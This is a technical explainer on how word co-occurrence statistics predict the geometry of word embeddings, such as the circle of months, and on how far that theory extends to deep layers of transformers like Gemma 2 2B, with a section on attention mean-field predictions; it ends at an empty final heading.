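# Do statistical theories of word-embedding geometry extend to the deep layers of transformers?

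## How word statistics predict the shape of word embeddings

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word in a language model. Training on large amounts of text produces embeddings in which words with related meanings have vectors that are close together. Some groups of words also form recognizable shapes. For example, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, even though nobody programs that order into the model.

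Papers from 2025 and 2026 derive the month circle, and other shapes like it, from how often words occur near one another in text. The proofs apply to static embeddings, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. Current large language models are transformers, networks of many layers in which a word's vector depends on the text before it. Researchers have found month circles in the middle layers of these networks too, but it is harder to determine whether the same statistics explain them.

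### From word counts to M*

The proof starts from the co-occurrence matrix, which records how often words appear near each other. To build it, we slide a window of a few words along a large body of text and count how often each pair of vocabulary words falls inside the window. Dividing each count by the total for all pairs gives the matrix entry P(i,j), the probability that a pair drawn at random from those counted consists of words i and j.

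Raw co-occurrence mostly reflects how common the words are, since "the" appears near almost every word, so it is more useful to compare P(i,j) with the value expected by chance. If words occurred independently, P(i,j) would equal P(i)P(j), the product of the two words' frequencies. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of P(i,j) to P(i)P(j). It is zero for pairs that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, positive for pairs that co-occur more often, and negative for pairs that co-occur less often.

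The recent theory uses a close relative of PMI, the normalized co-occurrence matrix M*:

M*(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the actual and chance values. For a pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance predicts, PMI is 0.69 and M* is 0.67, so the choice between them hardly matters near chance. At ten times chance, PMI is 2.30 and M* is 1.64. For a pair that never co-occurs, PMI is minus infinity and M* is −2. This lower bound matters because most pairs in a large vocabulary co-occur rarely or never.

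### Why training finds the top eigenmodes

The best-known algorithm for static embeddings is word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. It starts with small random vectors and goes through a text. Whenever two words occur together, it adjusts their vectors slightly to increase their inner product. The inner product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and it is large when long vectors point the same way. For each real pair, the algorithm also draws k random pairs and decreases their inner products.

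Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) derives where these opposing pushes balance. Suppose the vectors have enough coordinates that each inner product x can be optimized independently. The upward pushes are then proportional to how often the pair occurs, and the downward pushes to k times how often it would occur by chance. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives x = PMI − log k. Word2vec therefore factorizes a matrix without building it, by searching for vectors whose inner products reproduce a table of PMI values shifted by a constant.

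Real embeddings have a few hundred coordinates for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, which is far too few for every inner product to reach its target. The trained embeddings are therefore a compromise, and the 2014 result does not identify which one. Levy and Goldberg showed that training penalizes errors on frequent pairs more heavily than errors on rare ones, but there is no general formula for a factorization with such weights. They also tried the standard unweighted factorization, which a textbook procedure computes exactly, and it did worse than word2vec on analogy questions.

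Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the compromise for a slightly altered version of word2vec. They made two changes. They replaced the training loss by its Taylor polynomial around zero, which is accurate while inner products are small, and they set the weights so that every pair of words counts equally. Write p for the actual co-occurrence probability of a pair and q for the chance value. Up to its weight, the pair then contributes

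(p + q)·x²/4 − (p − q)·x

to the loss. This is a parabola in x with its lowest point at x = 2(p − q)/(p + q), and that value is exactly M*. Completing the square for every pair turns the whole loss into the sum of squared differences between the inner products and the entries of M*.

The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem gives the embeddings whose inner products best approximate M*. Because M* is symmetric, it splits into eigenmodes, each with an eigenvector that assigns a number to every word and an eigenvalue that measures how much that pattern contributes to the table. The best approximation with d coordinates keeps the d modes with the largest eigenvalues, provided these are positive. If mode m has eigenvalue λ and assigns the number φ(i) to word i, then coordinate m of that word's embedding is √λ·φ(i). Each principal component of the embeddings (the directions along which the cloud of vectors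 spreads most, in order) is therefore one eigenmode of M*. The theorem determines the embeddings up to a rotation or reflection of the whole cloud, which changes no distances. Equivalently, it determines their Gram matrix, the table of all inner products between the vectors.

There is good evidence that the altered algorithm closely approximates real word2vec. Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional embeddings for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on a standard set of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Word2vec got 68.0% right, and factorizing M* directly, without training, got 66.3%. Factorizing PMI in the same way got only 8.4%, because PMI runs toward minus infinity for words that rarely occur together, and these extreme values dominate a least-squares fit. A common fix, setting all negative PMI values to zero, raised the score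 to 50.6%. The leading principal components of word2vec and its approximation also agree. In both, the top three separate out biography, government and geography, which are common encyclopedia subjects.

The 2025 analysis also describes the course of training. When training starts from very small random vectors, modes grow one after another. A mode with eigenvalue λ and initial size s appears after a time of about (1/λ)·ln(λ/s²), so the strongest patterns in the text come first and weak ones much later. Stopping early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. The argument for random starting vectors discards some terms that the researchers expect to stay small, and they leave a fully rigorous bound to later work. It also assumes that a word has the same vector whether it is being predicted or is part of the surroundings, whereas word2vec trains a separate vector for each role.

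### Twelve months on a circle

Because M* determines the embeddings, it also determines their shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examines the entries of M* for families of words with a natural order, such as months, years and places. It computes M* for the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia (2.72 billion tokens after cleaning), with a window of up to 16 words on either side. In the twelve-by-twelve block for the months, each entry depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are, so the entry for January and March is about the same as the entry for June and August.

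This property, called translation symmetry, means that P(i,j) equals P(i)P(j) times some function of the distance between i and j. The entries of M* then also depend only on distance, through a function called the kernel. Because the year wraps around, each row of the month block is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is circulant, and its eigenvectors don't depend on the values of its entries.

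To see why, let c(a) be the entry for two months a steps apart, and take a wave that completes n cycles in a year, v(j) = exp(2πi·nj/12), where j numbers the months and i is the square root of −1. Multiplying the matrix by this wave produces, at month j, the sum over a of c(a)·v(j + a). Moving the wave along by a months multiplies it by exp(2πi·na/12), which does not depend on j, so the sum is v(j) times a fixed number. This means v is an eigenvector, and the fixed number, its eigenvalue, is the strength of frequency n in the kernel. The distance between two months is the same in either direction, so c(a) = c(−a), and the waves for n and −n have equal eigenvalues and combine into a cosine and a sine. For twelve months this gives five cosine–sine pairs, one wave that alternates between +1 and −1 from month to month, and a constant that disappears when one subtracts the average vector.

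If the once-a-year pair of eigenvectors has the largest eigenvalue, each month's top two coordinates are the cosine and sine of its position in the year, with equal amplitude, so the months go once around a circle in calendar order.

Whether that pair does come out on top depends on the kernel. On Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues find that an exponential fits well: the association falls off as exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the distance and σ sets how quickly it fades. They measure position on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes neighboring months 1/6 apart and the whole year 2 units long. They also add up the repeats of each month in other years, since a mention of January near "April" may mean the January three months before or the one nine months after. A wave with n cycles a year has wavenumber k = πn on this scale, and in the limit of many closely spaced dates its squared amplitude is

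2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

With σ = 1, chosen for illustration, the kernel declines from about 1.16 for neighboring months to 0.85 for months half a year apart. The limiting formula gives squared amplitudes of about 0.184 for one cycle a year, 0.049 for two and 0.022 for three. The exact formula for twelve points gives 0.189, 0.054 and 0.028, so the limit is a fair approximation. Roughly three fifths of the spread lies in the circle, and the rest is in the overtones.

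The higher-frequency waves are still large enough to see. Amplitude is the square root of these numbers, so the wave with two cycles a year is about half as large as the radius of the circle. Plotted in three dimensions, the ring of months bends up and down twice on its way around, like a saddle (a "Pringle" in the paper's caption). Higher frequencies add finer ripples. The circle is clean because the kernel fades slowly. As its reach, σ, shrinks toward zero, all frequencies approach the same amplitude and no two-dimensional picture stands out.

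On a scale with two ends, such as historical years, the matrix is not circulant because the years at either end have neighbors on only one side. The eigenmodes are still waves, but the ends make their frequencies non-integer, and the curve does not close into a ring.

The theory's fit to real text is imperfect. The diagonal entries of the month block, which pair each month with itself, depart from the exponential, but adding the same amount to every diagonal entry shifts all eigenvalues equally and doesn't change the eigenvectors or their order. A more serious problem is that the simple version of the theorem assumes M* has no negative eigenvalues, while on Wikipedia it has about as many negative ones as positive. When each word has separate vectors for its two roles, as in real word2vec, the embeddings reproduce a version of M* whose eigenvalues are replaced by their absolute values. This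 version has the same symmetry but a different kernel, which is harder to measure. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their formulas usually get the frequencies and relative amplitudes of the shapes right but miss their absolute size. The theory also covers only attributes that vary continuously. An earlier paper on analogies covers yes-or-no attributes such as gender, but neither covers hierarchical relations between words (a sparrow is a bird, a bird is an animal).

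### The circle without its own data

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on the months' co-occurrence with one another. They set all 144 month-month entries of M* to zero, as if the months co-occurred only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors were close to the deleted values.

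The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but the experiment behind the published figure edited the co-occurrence table instead. Deleting sentences would also have changed how often months appear with other words, whereas the edited table leaves those entries intact. These entries produce the circle, because two months that appear with many of the same words get similar vectors even if they never appear together. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, while the reverse is true of "beach".

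In a smaller experiment, the researchers used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month-month entries set to zero, and the circle reappeared. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the circle did not reappear and the months came out in no clear order. They had chosen the seasonal words by scoring every word on how its association with the months rises and falls over the year. A handful of suitable words is therefore enough to recover the circle. Randomly chosen words also helped, but the circle improved more slowly as they were added.

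The result of the main experiment depends on the embeddings having fewer dimensions than there are words. With as many dimensions as words, and in the idealized case without negative eigenvalues, the inner products would in theory reproduce every entry of the table, so the hole would show up in the embeddings and the circle would be gone. A thousand dimensions cannot reproduce all 625 million entries of a 25,000-by-25,000 table. They capture the patterns that many words share, and a hole of 144 entries is too small to be one of them.

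To explain this, the 2026 paper introduces a latent variable, a quantity that nobody records in the text but that influences it. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has a favorite date t(i), and its probability rises near that date:

P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − t(i))]

where g is a symmetric bump that averages to zero over the year. Assume that, once the date is given, words occur independently. Averaging over all dates then gives a co-occurrence probability that depends on the two words only through their own frequencies and the difference between their favorite dates. Translation symmetry, which the first theorem had to assume, is now a consequence, and it extends from the twelve months to every word with a season.

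The leading modes are robust to erasing the month block when there are many seasonal words. With N such words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N, while the erasure changes a fixed number of entries. Standard matrix perturbation theory bounds how far eigenvectors can turn by the size of the change relative to the gap, so the erasure's effect on the leading modes shrinks toward zero as N grows. The model is simplified, with evenly spread dates and one bump shape for all words. In an extended version that also gives words yes-or-no attributes, season and attributes occupy separate directions and the circle remains.

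### Where the proof stops

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each in a table much like the one word2vec produces. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from other positions. It computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at this and each earlier position. It rescales the inner products of the query with the keys and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values and adds a linear transformation of it to the residual stream. Several such units, called heads, run in parallel with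 different weights. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts all the matrices at once to raise the probability of the token that actually follows.

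M* has one row for each word, while a deep layer has one vector for each word in each context. For the Wikipedia corpus above, that is 25,000 rows compared with 2.72 billion vectors in every layer. No entry of M* corresponds to the inner product of "March" in one article with "March" in another. A transformer can also give "May" the month and "may" the verb different vectors, whereas a static embedding has a single vector for all of the word's uses. Because the word also expresses permission and possibility, its static embedding sits off the circle, and Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they compute the principal components for their plots.

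The algebra also doesn't carry over to transformers. Word2vec training adjusts the word vectors directly, so each inner product can move toward its target. Transformer training changes the vector for "March" in a particular sentence only indirectly, by adjusting matrices that act on every token and affect the vector through several rounds of attention and nonlinear functions. The training loss has no simple target with which to complete the square, either. It depends on whole stretches of preceding text, so two corpora with identical pair counts could train quite different transformers. Extending the theory to the deep layers therefore requires finding a statistic that plays the role of M*, then working out how attention and the MLPs change the shape it predicts.

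Claims that the theory "extends" to transformers vary in strength. The weakest is that vectors from a deep layer have the shape that the word-embedding theory predicts. Karkada and colleagues report such a match for the months, which form a ring in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The match is evidence, since the prediction came from Wikipedia counts and could have failed, but it doesn't show how the shape arose. The layers may have carried it over from the token embedding table, or they may have built it anew because a ring is useful for calendar arithmetic.

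A measured prediction goes further by using a measurement from inside the trained model, such as the average attention weight from each word to each other word, to calculate what shape a later layer should have. If the prediction is correct, it explains how the layers keep or change the shape, but not why training produced those attention weights.

We can derive the shape of static word embeddings from the data, the architecture and the training procedure alone, given the approximations in the loss and the weights that Karkada and colleagues made in 2025. The 2026 paper doesn't derive the shape of Gemma's representations of the months, and it leaves a theory of how representations adapt to context to future work.

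## Months, years and states inside Gemma 2 2B

Comparing a transformer with a static embedding requires a way to get one vector per word from the transformer. Karkada and colleagues did this by holding the context fixed. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts of three kinds, which differ only in what comes last:

- "The month of the year is x"
- "In the year x"
- "The location of the US state x"

Here x is a month, a year or one of the 48 contiguous states. The researchers recorded Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, a vector of 2,304 numbers, at the last token of the prompt after each of the model's 26 layers. This gives one table per layer, with a row for each month, year or state. Each table has principal components and a Gram matrix, just as a static embedding does.

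For months and years, the prediction comes from Wikipedia alone. The researchers fitted the exponential kernel to the month and year blocks of M* and calculated the resulting curves. The states are unevenly spaced, so no formula gives their eigenmodes. The researchers instead assumed that the association between two states falls off as exp(−d/20), where d is roughly the distance between their centers in degrees, and computed the modes numerically. They chose the 20 by eye and report that the patterns hardly depend on it. The comparison for states therefore uses no measured counts and tests whether a simple dependence on distance gives the right patterns.

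The researchers also ran the state prompts through EmbeddingGemma, a model with 308 million parameters that turns a whole text into a single vector of 768 numbers.

### What the plots show

The months form a ring in Gemma 2 2B. The years form an open, rippled curve, as the theory predicts. The strongest patterns among the states vary slowly across the map in both Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma.

Of the three cases, the years are the most informative about what the layers do. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so its embedding table has no row for "1735". The vector at the end of "In the year 1735" starts out as the vector for the digit 5, as do the vectors for 1835 and 1935. The 321 years in the plots, 1700 to 2020, start from only ten different vectors. The layers must therefore build the curve, using attention to bring in the earlier digits. Each month has its own token, so the layers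 could have carried the months' ring over from the embedding table.

The digits also affect the geometry in a way that the theory doesn't predict. Years that share their last digit, or their last two, have similar vectors, so the Gram matrix has bright lines away from its diagonal. There is no reason to expect these lines in the Wikipedia embeddings, which treat each year as a single word.

Something similar happens with the states. The strongest mode in Gemma 2 2B separates states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia and North Dakota, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues drop this mode and compare the later ones with the theory. That is reasonable, because they can identify its cause, but the largest difference among Gemma's state vectors is still unrelated to geography.

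### How close the match is

The evidence for agreement consists mainly of plots. Karkada and colleagues do not say which of the 26 layers their main figures show, and they report no numerical fit for any layer, so it is unclear whether the match holds throughout the network or only in some layers. Each map of the states also has its own color scale, so the maps show where each mode is high or low but not how strong it is relative to the others.

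The theory gets the absolute size of the shapes wrong even for static embeddings, and in Gemma nothing relates the units of M* to those of the residual stream. The relative sizes of the waves are easier to test. One could fit the kernel to Wikipedia, calculate the share of the months' variance that should lie in the once-a-year pair, and compare it with the actual share after each layer. The paper contains no such test.

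A test of this kind would be more demanding than looking for a ring. Months form a ring whenever their similarity depends only on the time between them and fades with that time. Word counts have this property, but pressure during training to do calendar arithmetic well might also produce it. The ring is evidence that Gemma's month vectors have translation symmetry, while the relative strengths of the overtones would help to show whether their similarities follow the same kernel as in text.

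### Why "May" returns to the circle

Gemma differs most clearly from a static embedding in how it represents the word "May". Karkada and colleagues ran the months through Gemma twice, once as bare tokens and once in the prompt "The month of the year is x". May starts out of place relative to the circle and stays that way through the layers when the months are bare tokens, but the distortion fades in later layers when the model is given the longer prompt.

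A static embedding can't do this. The Wikipedia text is in lowercase, so the month and the verb share one row of M*. Let s be the share of occurrences of "may" that refer to the month, and let R be the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence with some other word. Then

R(may) = s·R(month) + (1 − s)·R(verb)

Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the occurrences of "May" refer to the month, that the month appears near "June" six times as often as chance predicts, and that the verb appears near it 0.8 times as often. The combined ratio is 1.84, which gives an M* entry of 0.59, compared with 1.43 for the month alone. The verb therefore weakens May's association with neighboring months. It also adds associations that the other months lack.

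We could try to reproduce Gemma's behavior by splitting the word's row in two, one for each meaning. The theory would then place the row for the month on the circle. But something outside the matrix would have to select the right row based on the prompt, and that selection would be a single jump, whereas Gemma's vector approaches the circle over several layers.

Alternatively, we could keep one row and let s vary. It would stay low for the bare token and rise toward 1, layer by layer, in the longer prompt. This describes the plots well enough, but s would then depend on the prompt and the layer, so we could no longer calculate it by counting in a corpus. To explain how s changes, we would need a theory of attention and MLPs, which Karkada and colleagues do not offer.

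A token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so the vectors for "The month of the year is" are identical in all twelve prompts. If this shared context added the same vector to every month, the whole ring would shift and May would still be out of place. The context must therefore affect May differently from the other months. For example, May's query could put more weight on the word "month", or the MLPs could respond differently to May's vector. The plots cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

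### How context moves other words

Words in general respond differently to the same context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured this for about 1,000 English words. They put each word into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept: w.") and five others, about such things as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. Subtracting the neutral vector from each of the others gives the displacement each new context causes.

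Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction describes what a context does. They examined four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B, at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. If a context added one fixed vector to every word, all the displacements would be parallel, but the strongest principal component of the displacement directions accounts for only 7% to 15% of their variance.

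A context does push words in a common direction, with large deviations for individual words. The 7% to 15% figure leaves out this shared movement because principal component analysis subtracts the average first. The paper also measures the spread of directions around the average, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees, compared with close to 90 degrees for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

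Static embeddings predict a small part of how words move. Words with higher average similarity to other words in word2vec tend to move less, with rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. Concrete words also deviate less from the average direction than abstract ones. These correlations are too weak to predict where a particular word will move, but they suggest some of the structure in word statistics carries over into the effects of context.

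Hu and colleagues also compared the Gram matrices of about 300 words across models. At every depth, the language models' matrices are more similar to one another than to those of the static embeddings word2vec and GloVe. This shows that the language models share structure that these static embeddings lack. The researchers take it as evidence that co-occurrence statistics don't explain the similarity. But the language models all processed the same prompt around each word, while the static embeddings had no prompt. Statistics of longer stretches of text could still account for the shared structure.

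For a family of very similar words, context may mostly shift all their vectors by the same amount in the same direction. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took short excerpts of web text that end in a day of the week and replaced the day with each of the other six. Different excerpts shifted the seven vectors together without rotating them around their circle. Subtracting the average vector removes such a shift, which helps explain why a theory of static embeddings can describe the days or months in a transformer. May is an exception because, unlike words such as "October", it has more than one meaning, and the prompt rules one out.

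### Circles in other models, and what they do

Researchers knew about these circles before a theory explained them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them without choosing the words in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, which removes most other information about the token and its context.

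This procedure produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues also checked whether such a shape is just two simpler features plotted together. For example, latitude and longitude could be two separate features if knowing one didn't help predict the other. On a circle, each coordinate restricts the other's possible values, and no rotation of the axes removes this dependence.

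They then studied calendar arithmetic, such as finding the month that comes a given number of months after another. They intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that both models use them to compute the answers. Training could therefore keep or sharpen a circle because it helps the model calculate, as well as because it reflects word counts. The experiments don't show whether the circle or the calculation came first, since a model could get a circle from word statistics and later learn to calculate with it. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026) as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the computation.

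Researchers also disagree about whether the points between the words mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that adding an early time of day moves a weekday's vector toward the previous day, and a late time toward the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 22 clock times. The vectors moved in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

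Gupta and colleagues reached the same conclusion with an intervention. They took prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and pushed the vector for the day along the circle. This barely changed the hour that the model predicted. An equal push along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle and represents time of day elsewhere.

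This is compatible with the word-embedding theory, which assigns positions only to words, so the space between them is empty unless the corpus has words that belong there. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words in Wikipedia, the 365 dates filled in the yearly loop. A smooth line drawn through the seven weekdays has no intermediate words to support it.

### A theory that starts from distances

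Another theory of these shapes does not use word counts. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) assume a distance between any two values of a concept, such as the time of year, and ask how it relates to distance in activation space.

They make two main assumptions. The first is that each value of the concept has its own direction in activation space, and this direction changes continuously with the value. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one) is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

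They prove from these assumptions that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small step, this is approximately −2g′(0)·d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero and is negative. The length of the step is therefore d times a constant, and adding up many small steps gives the length of the whole path. The result holds even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

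Modell and colleagues tested this on the twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues had extracted from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The years lie along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years are farther apart on the curve, so the spacing does not match the number of years between two dates. The researchers then measured time by the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. On this scale, the distance between two dates has a correlation of 0.99 with their distance on the curve.

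The second result is weaker evidence than it looks from the number, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the first scale had failed, and a theory that accepts any distance can fit many curves. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a plausible distance to start from, and that one may be hard to find for a concept such as emotion. They also plotted days and months from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where the apparent circles bend into a third dimension, but the distance tests they report for dates and colors use a text-embedding model from OpenAI.

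The word-embedding theory can supply the missing distance, but an exponential kernel breaks an assumption of Modell and colleagues, because near zero it falls in proportion to d, not d². The straight-line distance between neighboring dates then grows as the square root of d, so doubling the number of dates makes the curve through them about 1.4 times as long, and its length has no limit. The high-frequency waves cause this. If we keep only the strongest few waves, which are smooth cosines and sines, the similarity falls in proportion to d² and the assumption holds. In their experiments with text embeddings, Modell and colleagues had to project the vectors onto the first few principal components before the distances fitted well.

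### Time and place across the layers

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) provides some evidence about individual layers. It studies the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B. Each input is just a creator and a title, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and Modell recorded the vector at the last token. The method searches for the functions of the year that are easiest to read from this vector with a linear formula, rather than trying to predict only the year itself. One function might rise and fall over a few decades. Together, these functions determine the shape of a curve in activation space.

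Prediction accuracy increases through the first half of the layers and then levels off. The same happens for the locations of 17,381 US places. Modell also modified the residual stream by adding vectors that trace the time curve. This changed the release years that Llama gave when completing a prompt, so the curve is part of how the model produces its answer.

These results extend the puzzle of the Gemma years, because the prompt contains no date and the model has to recall one from the title. The block of M* for the number words "1950" to "2020" doesn't cover this case. A matrix that did would need rows for tens of thousands of titles, most of which span several tokens. Modell measured how much information about time is available at each layer, but did not compare the curve's shape with a prediction from word counts.

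## Averaging attention to follow word representations through the layers

The experiments on Gemma and Llama show the geometry at a given layer, but they don't calculate it from the previous layer. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) do this for averages in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They replace a word's many vectors with their mean and each head's changing attention with its mean, then predict the mean vectors layer by layer.

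The type centroid of a vocabulary token is the mean of its vectors at one layer, over all its occurrences in a corpus. ("Type" means the vocabulary entry, as opposed to a single use of it.) Centroids give each word one vector per layer, so we can compare each layer's Gram matrix with that of a static embedding. But like static embeddings, centroids don't separate a word's meanings, so the month "May" and the "May" that opens a question share a centroid.

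### From attention weights to a fixed table

At one position, an attention head adds this vector to the residual stream:

z = Σ p(i)·v(x(i))

The sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The vector at position i is x(i), and its attention weight is p(i). The value map v takes x(i) to what the head would add if all its attention went to position i.

To average this over a corpus, group the positions by type. In a given context that ends in a token of type s, let A(s,t) be the total attention on tokens of type t, and let u(t) be the average value of those tokens, weighted by attention. The head then adds the sum over t of A(s,t)·u(t). The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the average over all contexts that end in s is

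Σ [mean A(s,t) · mean u(t) + cov(A(s,t), u(t))]

with the sum over all types t. Up to this point the formula is exact. Adler and colleagues then make two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the covariance is negligible, so the weight a head gives a word is unrelated to the word's value. This fails for a head whose weights depend on the word's meaning. Suppose half the occurrences of "May" are the month, with a value of 1 in some direction, and half are the verb, with a value of 0. If a head gives the month a weight of 0.3 and the verb 0.1, it adds 0.15 on average in that direction. Multiplying the average weight, 0.2, by the average value, 0.5, gives only 0.10.

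The second assumption is that mean u(t) is close to v(c(t)), the value map applied to the centroid c(t). The two would be equal if the value map were linear and the words before s were typical examples of their types. The map is linear except for an initial normalization step, which rescales the vector to a standard size.

Write P(s,t) for mean A(s,t), the average attention that s pays to t. The predicted contribution of the head to the centroid of s is then

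Σ P(s,t)·v(c(t))

P is called the attention mean field, after the mean field in physics, which replaces the fluctuating influence of many particles with its average. Each head in each layer has its own table P, and each row of the table sums to one.

P also depends directly on co-occurrence. It equals W(s,t)·n(s,t), where n(s,t) is the average number of times t appears in the text up to and including s, and W(s,t) is the average attention per appearance. n is itself a co-occurrence count, though its window is the entire preceding input and includes nothing after s. If a head spread its attention evenly, its P would therefore be little more than a co-occurrence table. W contains whatever preferences the head has learned.

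### The rollout, step by step

The calculation starts from the model's token embeddings, which are the centroids at layer 0. Each layer then takes three steps:

1. For every head and every type s, compute the sum of P(s,t)·v(c(t)).
2. Add the contributions of all heads to the centroid of s.
3. Apply the layer's MLP once to the result, and add its output.

The new centroids are the input to the next layer, which has its own P tables. Apart from P, the calculation uses only the model's trained weights. It has no parameters to fit, and it does not use the true centroids of later layers to correct its estimates.

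Here is an invented example with three types, one head and vectors of two numbers. The first coordinate marks months and the second marks winter. "December" starts at (1, 0.2), "July" at (1, −0.2) and "snow" at (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let the value map leave vectors unchanged. The rows of P are:

| Query | December | July | snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| July | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
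| snow | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For "December", the head adds 0.5·(1, 0.2) + 0.1·(1, −0.2) + 0.4·(0, 1) = (0.6, 0.48), which moves the word's centroid to (1.6, 0.68). "July" moves to (1.9, −0.24) and "snow" to (0.5, 1.56). The gap between the two months on the winter coordinate grows from 0.4 to 0.92 because "December" attends to "snow" more than "July" does.

Suppose the MLP then doubles the winter coordinate when it is positive and leaves it unchanged when it is negative. "December" ends at (1.6, 1.36), "snow" at (0.5, 3.12), and "July" stays where it was.

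### How accurate the predictions are

Adler and colleagues measured P on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages used to train GPT-2, in samples of 1.5 to 2 million tokens. They tracked each model's 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up 64% to 68% of the text. Two extra columns in P record attention to the first position of the input and to all other tokens. For GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, they measured P on one half of the documents and the true centroids on the other.

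Adler and colleagues use the centered cosine as their main score. They subtract the average of all 1,000 centroids from each one, do the same for the predictions, and take the cosine of the angle between each word's predicted and true vectors. Without the subtraction, a large offset that all words share would give almost any prediction a high score. The table gives the average over words and layers for the measured P and for the alternatives they tried.

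| What supplies the attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured P | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| No context: the token alone after a start marker | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258* |
| The average row of P for every word | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| Even attention to all tracked words | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.061* |
| Rows of P shuffled among words | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245* |
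| First layer's P in every layer | 0.561 | 0.712 | 0.591 |
| P averaged over layers | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.114* |

\* Numerical instability lowers these figures.

A cosine of 0.907 corresponds to an angle of about 25 degrees. Adler and colleagues also compared the pairwise similarities among the predicted centroids with those among the true centroids, and report consistent results. This comparison tests how the centroids are arranged relative to one another, regardless of rotation.

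The predictions are less accurate in absolute terms. In GPT-2, the average distance between a predicted centroid and the true one is 43% of the average distance from the center of the cloud. The figure is 59% in Gemma and 64% in Qwen.

The controls show that P has to be specific to each word. Giving every word the same average row lowers GPT-2's score from 0.907 to 0.786. Shuffling the rows, so that each word gets another's attention pattern, lowers it further, to 0.672, because incorrect word-specific information does more harm than having none. The pattern also has to change with depth. Reusing the first layer's table in every layer gives GPT-2 a score of 0.561, which is lower than when each token is run without context.

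Most attention goes to positions other than the tracked words. The first position of the input, where unneeded attention appears to go, receives about 40% in GPT-2 and Gemma, 49% in Qwen, and 65% in two Llama models. Between 11% and 18% goes to tokens outside the top 1,000, which the rollout represents by a single vector. Words for less common concepts have no centroid of their own in this test.

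### Can co-occurrence replace P?

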